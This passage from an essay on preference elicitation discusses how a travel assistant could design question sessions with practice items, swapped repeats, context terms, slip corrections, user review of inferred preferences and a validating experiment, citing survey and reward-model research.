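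Other projects forbid ties and combine several people's judgments. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), at least three annotators choose between each pair of reports, and the majority decides. Adding raters reduces random error. Broukhim and colleagues estimate the reliability of a single rater at 0.24 for text and 0.31 for speech, where 1 is perfect, and that of an average over about nine raters at 0.74 and 0.81. But adding raters doesn't remove a bias they share, and a vote doesn't help in learning what one traveller wants.

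### Practice that teaches the screen, not the answer

People's first answers can be unusually noisy. In *The first time is the hardest*, Carlsson, Raun Mørkbak and Bøye Olsen (2010) asked people to make 16 choices between chicken breast fillets, with the last eight repeating the first eight. The amount people seemed willing to pay rose significantly in the second set for two of the four features. Most of the difference came from the first choice, which was much noisier than the rest, and the changes were no longer significant without it. The researchers concluded that people had been learning how the task worked, not what they wanted, and found no sign of fatigue.

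So a learner should probably treat the first two or three questions as practice and discard the answers. These questions could be about something else, such as hotel rooms, so that their prices don't anchor judgments of the flights.

Practice that goes further and teaches people how to judge can change their answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had people compare the paths of a simulated vehicle that lost a point for every move and gained points for collecting coins and reaching a goal. They taught some people to judge a path by its total points and others to judge it by how good its decisions were. Each group's answers closely followed the rule it had learned. The researchers intended this, since they had fixed the vehicle's goals beforehand and wanted answers that fit the learner's response model. But an assistant is trying to find out how the traveller weighs price against time. If it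 trains her to weigh them in a particular way, her answers will become more consistent but less informative about her. The training may also be tiring. In a follow-up, people who had learned one of the rules no longer followed it in a new setting.

### Repeats, rewordings and interviews

A repeated question should show its two options with their sides swapped and come after a different kind of question, so that whatever influenced the first answer doesn't also influence the second.

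Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, did part of this in new versions of eight published studies. After five comparisons, they showed people the first one again with the sides swapped. On average, people gave the same answer 77% of the time, and none of the 9,472 people in their surveys reported noticing a repeat. Agreement was about the same when the sides were not swapped, so position had little influence in these studies. In a separate survey with a week between the two rounds, agreement was 79.5% for comparisons of whole candidates, but 87% to 97% for ordinary questions about the same policies and parties. This suggests that weighing several features at once makes people inconsistent.

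Clayton and colleagues use the agreement rate to correct the results. They first find the share of answers that are slips, τ, from the share of repeats that differ, which is again 2τ(1 − τ). Then

corrected share = (observed share − τ) / (1 − 2τ)

Agreement of 77% implies that τ, the rate of slips, is about 13%. Slips pull the observed share towards 50%, so if 60% of travellers chose the faster flight, the corrected share is higher, at (0.60 − 0.13)/(1 − 0.27), or 64%.

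The correction assumes that errors are unrelated to what people prefer. Clayton and colleagues found that agreement hardly depended on which profiles people compared or how different they were, whereas the kidney studies found clearly lower stability on close calls. Both results may be right, because a pair that is close for one respondent is easy for another, and an average over respondents hides this. But a learner selects each person's own close calls, so an error rate measured on ordinary questions will probably be too low for the selected ones. The correction also can't remove a bias that respondents share. If most people pick the faster flight only because it comes first, the correction will make their apparent preference for speed stronger.

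Rewording a question tests for framing effects. The assistant could ask whether the traveller would pay $80 more to save four hours, and later whether she would accept four more hours to save $80. In a small survey by Ghafouri and colleagues, about 13% of annotators gave inconsistent scores after minimal changes of wording. Before treating different answers as inconsistent, designers should show both versions to a separate group and ask whether they describe the same choice, because some people may think that giving up four hours is different from failing to save them.

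Repeating or rewording a question does not reveal that a person consistently misunderstands it. To detect such misunderstandings, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend cognitive interviews, in which people explain how they understood a question. An interviewer could go through a dozen queries the learner selected, including the strangest, and ask people to describe each situation in their own words.

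Asking people why they chose an option is less useful. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but none mentioned its position, and they gave reasons based on differences that didn't exist. An interview can show that someone misread a question, but it probably won't reveal that the order of the options decided their answer.

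### Context terms in the response model

If designers have randomised the sides and the sequence, they can add both to the response model. Let A be the faster flight. Then

P(choose A) = logistic(u(A) − u(B) + s × side + c × previous)

Here side is +1 if the faster flight comes first and −1 if it comes second, and previous is +1 if the last question mentioned a higher price and −1 if it mentioned a lower one. The learner estimates s and c along with the preferences. If both are 0.5 and the traveller values the two flights equally, she picks the faster one this often:

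| | Faster flight first | Faster flight second |
|---|---|---|
| After a higher price | 73% | 50% |
| After a lower price | 50% | 27% |

Comparing the columns gives s, and comparing the rows gives c. The average of all four is 50%, which is right for a tie. If the assistant only ever raises its prices, the top row is empty, so it can't estimate c.

Developers have begun to do something similar for language models that act as judges. *DIAL* (2026) separates the effect of display order from a model's preferences, then uses a limited number of human comparisons to decide how far to rely on those preferences. There is less evidence on how well such terms work for people, whose biases may vary more. The formula also covers only the influences that someone thought to include. It assumes that the previous price has the same effect whatever her answer to it was, but many of the order effects in the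 General Social Survey depended on the earlier answer.

### A session of 60 questions

The kidney studies used sessions of 60 comparisons, which take about ten minutes at the speed their participants answered. A learner could divide a session of that length as follows, after a few practice questions:

| Block | Placement | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 40 selected | Random sides, with higher and lower prices equally likely to come first | This person's preferences |
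| 10 random | Four at the start, six among the selected questions | How well the learner predicts ordinary choices |
| 10 repeats | Six selected questions after a gap of at least ten, and the four opening questions at the end, all with the sides swapped and a few reworded | How often answers change, and what changes them |

Repeating the opening questions at the end is a rough test of whether the session has changed people's judgments. If fewer travellers agree at the end than at the start to pay $100 to save four hours, the questions in between may have lowered what they will pay. But tiredness could have the same effect, so a firm conclusion requires a comparison group.

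These checks reduce the information a session provides. If a random question provides a quarter as much information as a selected one, and repeats provide none, the session provides as much information as 42.5 selected questions instead of 60, a loss of 29%. The real loss is smaller, because repeating a question also provides some information.

Ten repeats, like ten random questions, are too few to judge one person, so designers should pool them across people. Context effects require even more answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two versions of a question, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need

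answers per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a shift from 50% to 60%, this is 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24)/0.01, or about 385 answers per version. One traveller would have to answer 770 close calls over 13 full sessions, and her preferences might change in the meantime. But 200 people who each answer 40 selected questions provide 4,000 answers with the faster flight first and 4,000 with it second, enough to detect a shift of about three percentage points. Designers should therefore estimate s and c from answers pooled across people.

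They should also look for these effects in questions where the two options are nearly tied, because shifts are easier to detect there. An influence that moves an option from 50% to 60% would move a 95% choice only to 96.6%, and detecting that smaller shift would take about 2,400 answers per version.

An average across people can still help with an individual. Suppose that s averages 0.1 in the population with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that one traveller's own answers suggest 0.6 with a standard error of 0.26. A standard way to combine the two is to move from the average towards her own figure by

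0.2² / (0.2² + 0.26²) = 37%

of the distance, which gives 0.1 + 0.37 × 0.5, or about 0.29. The learner corrects for her unusual lean without taking a noisy estimate at face value.

### What each result should change

A check is useful only if the designers have decided what to do when an answer fails it. Ghafouri and colleagues propose different treatment for different kinds of response. They would exclude or down-weight non-attitudes, improve the questions that lead people to construct preferences, and repair faulty tasks, while keeping real preferences even when people disagree. Applied to a learner's queries, this might look as follows:

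| Result | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Her repeats contradict each other, and changing the price makes no difference | She has no opinion or isn't paying attention | Down-weight her answers to this kind of question |
| Her answer changes with the sides, the wording or the previous question | The presentation decides a close call | Ask again in the opposite arrangement, and fit a context term |
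| Interviewees describe the situation differently, or many people lack information | People are answering different questions | Repair the question and set the old answers aside |
| Her answers are stable but differ from other people's | People want different things | Keep the disagreement |
| Her answers settle into a new pattern | She has changed her mind or found a shortcut | Ask which answers she stands by |

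A learner can give answers less weight by including slips in the response model. Suppose the repeats show that 13% of answers are slips, beyond the indecision that the logistic formula already predicts. The learner then replaces each probability P with 0.13 + 0.74 × P. In the first example of the travel assistant, with $10, $20 and $30 an hour equally likely, one choice of the faster flight changed the probabilities to 8%, 33% and 59%. With slips included, the same choice changes them less, to 15%, 33% and 52%.

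Wrong labels matter most for close calls. Wu trained reward models, which predict people's preferences between chatbot replies, after reversing 30% of the labels. Reversing the labels of the closest pairs flipped 40% of one model's preferences, compared with 23% for the clearest pairs.

Two of the remedies could do harm if designers applied them carelessly. People with weak preferences contradict themselves fairly often, so excluding everyone who gives contradictory answers would skew the sample toward people who are certain. Stable disagreement can come from a consistent misunderstanding, so designers should conduct the interviews before deciding to keep it.

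### Letting people correct the estimate

At the end of a session, the assistant could show the traveller what it has inferred and let her change it. It should describe the consequences instead of the parameters. For example, it could tell her that it would pay up to $100 to save her four hours, and show which of several real flights it would book.

Her approval would be weak evidence that the estimate is right. Wu asked 50 people to choose between chatbot replies and then explain their choices. On some trials, the explanation page presented the rejected reply as the one the person had chosen. People failed to report 91% of 200 such swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none of their four. One person chose a sensible account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected reply for its accuracy, although it called Lucifer a planet.

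A review of flight preferences would probably do better than this, because Wu's participants judged unfamiliar text and couldn't see both replies while they explained their choice. Some also noticed more than they reported, since 40% showed some awareness of the swaps. In earlier experiments on moral attitudes, people detected a third to a half of the changes at the time. But those figures are still low, and people who have just answered clarifying questions seem to check advice less carefully.

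To make it harder for a traveller to approve a summary without thinking, the assistant could show her two, one with the value it inferred and one with a value 50% higher or lower. It would tell her that only one comes from her answers and ask which fits her better. If travellers pick the inferred summary only about half the time, their approval is weak evidence that a summary is accurate.

Corrections deserve more weight than approvals because they take effort to make, but the assistant should check them too. Suppose it inferred that a user values her time at $25 an hour, and she changes this to $15. It can then offer to save her four hours for $80, which is $20 an hour. She should accept if $25 is right and refuse if $15 is.

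The review should come last. Wu cites experiments in which people given false feedback about their political attitudes also changed how they intended to vote. A wrong summary might likewise persuade the traveller that she cares more about money than she does, and any later questions would then measure the effect of the summary.

### An experiment on the whole package

Most of these measures have some separate evidence behind them, but nobody seems to have tested them together on a learner's own queries. Researchers could randomly assign people to three groups to do this. One group would answer 60 random questions. Another would answer 60 questions selected by the learner, with a fixed layout and no safeguards. The third would complete the 60-question session with the opt-outs, the context terms and the final review.

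Before the review, all three groups would answer the same ten held-out questions about ordinary choices, with the options placed on random sides. If the group given selected questions without safeguards accepts $100 for four hours less often than the group given random questions, the selected questions have changed people's answers. If the group with safeguards matches the random-question group, the safeguards have prevented the change.

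To detect shifts in opposite directions, researchers could randomly split each selected-question group in half and start the learner's prices low for one half and high for the other. Any lasting effect of the starting price would then appear as a difference between the halves.

Each person's ten answers will resemble one another, so they give less information than ten answers from different people. If any two of them correlate at 0.2, researchers need 2.8 times as many answers (1 + 9 × 0.2) as they would if each came from a different person. Detecting an average shift of ten points would then take 108 people per group, and detecting a shift of five points would take about 440.

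A month later, everyone would answer the held-out questions again. A shift that remained would suggest that the questions had changed what people want, or at least what they say they want. Many people won't return. In the larger kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, only about a third of the people who passed the attention checks completed three or more sessions. If only a third came back, detecting a five-point shift would require starting with about 1,300 people per group.

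The last step is to test how well each group's estimates predict real choices. Researchers could recruit people already planning a trip and pay for one traveller in fifty to take the flight she picks from the actual timetable. For kidney allocation and most other moral questions, no such choice exists, and the best substitute may be people's judgments after reading arguments on both sides. Those would show whether people stand by their answers, but not what they would do.

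The prediction results matter as much as the shifts, because any distortion has to be weighed against the advantage of selected questions. In simulations with answers from a 2016 survey of American voters, *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys* matched the accuracy of 20 random questions with only about half as many selected ones. Those answers were already recorded, so they couldn't change with the order of the questions. The experiment would show how much of the advantage remains when answers can change.

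If the selected questions do shift people's answers, a fourth group could help explain why. Each person in it would get the exact sequence of questions that the learner had selected for someone else. They would see the same strange situations and runs of prices, but fewer of the questions would be close calls for them. If their answers shifted just as much, the cause would be the content of the questions. If their answers shifted less, the more likely cause would be that the learner had chosen questions that were close calls for each person.
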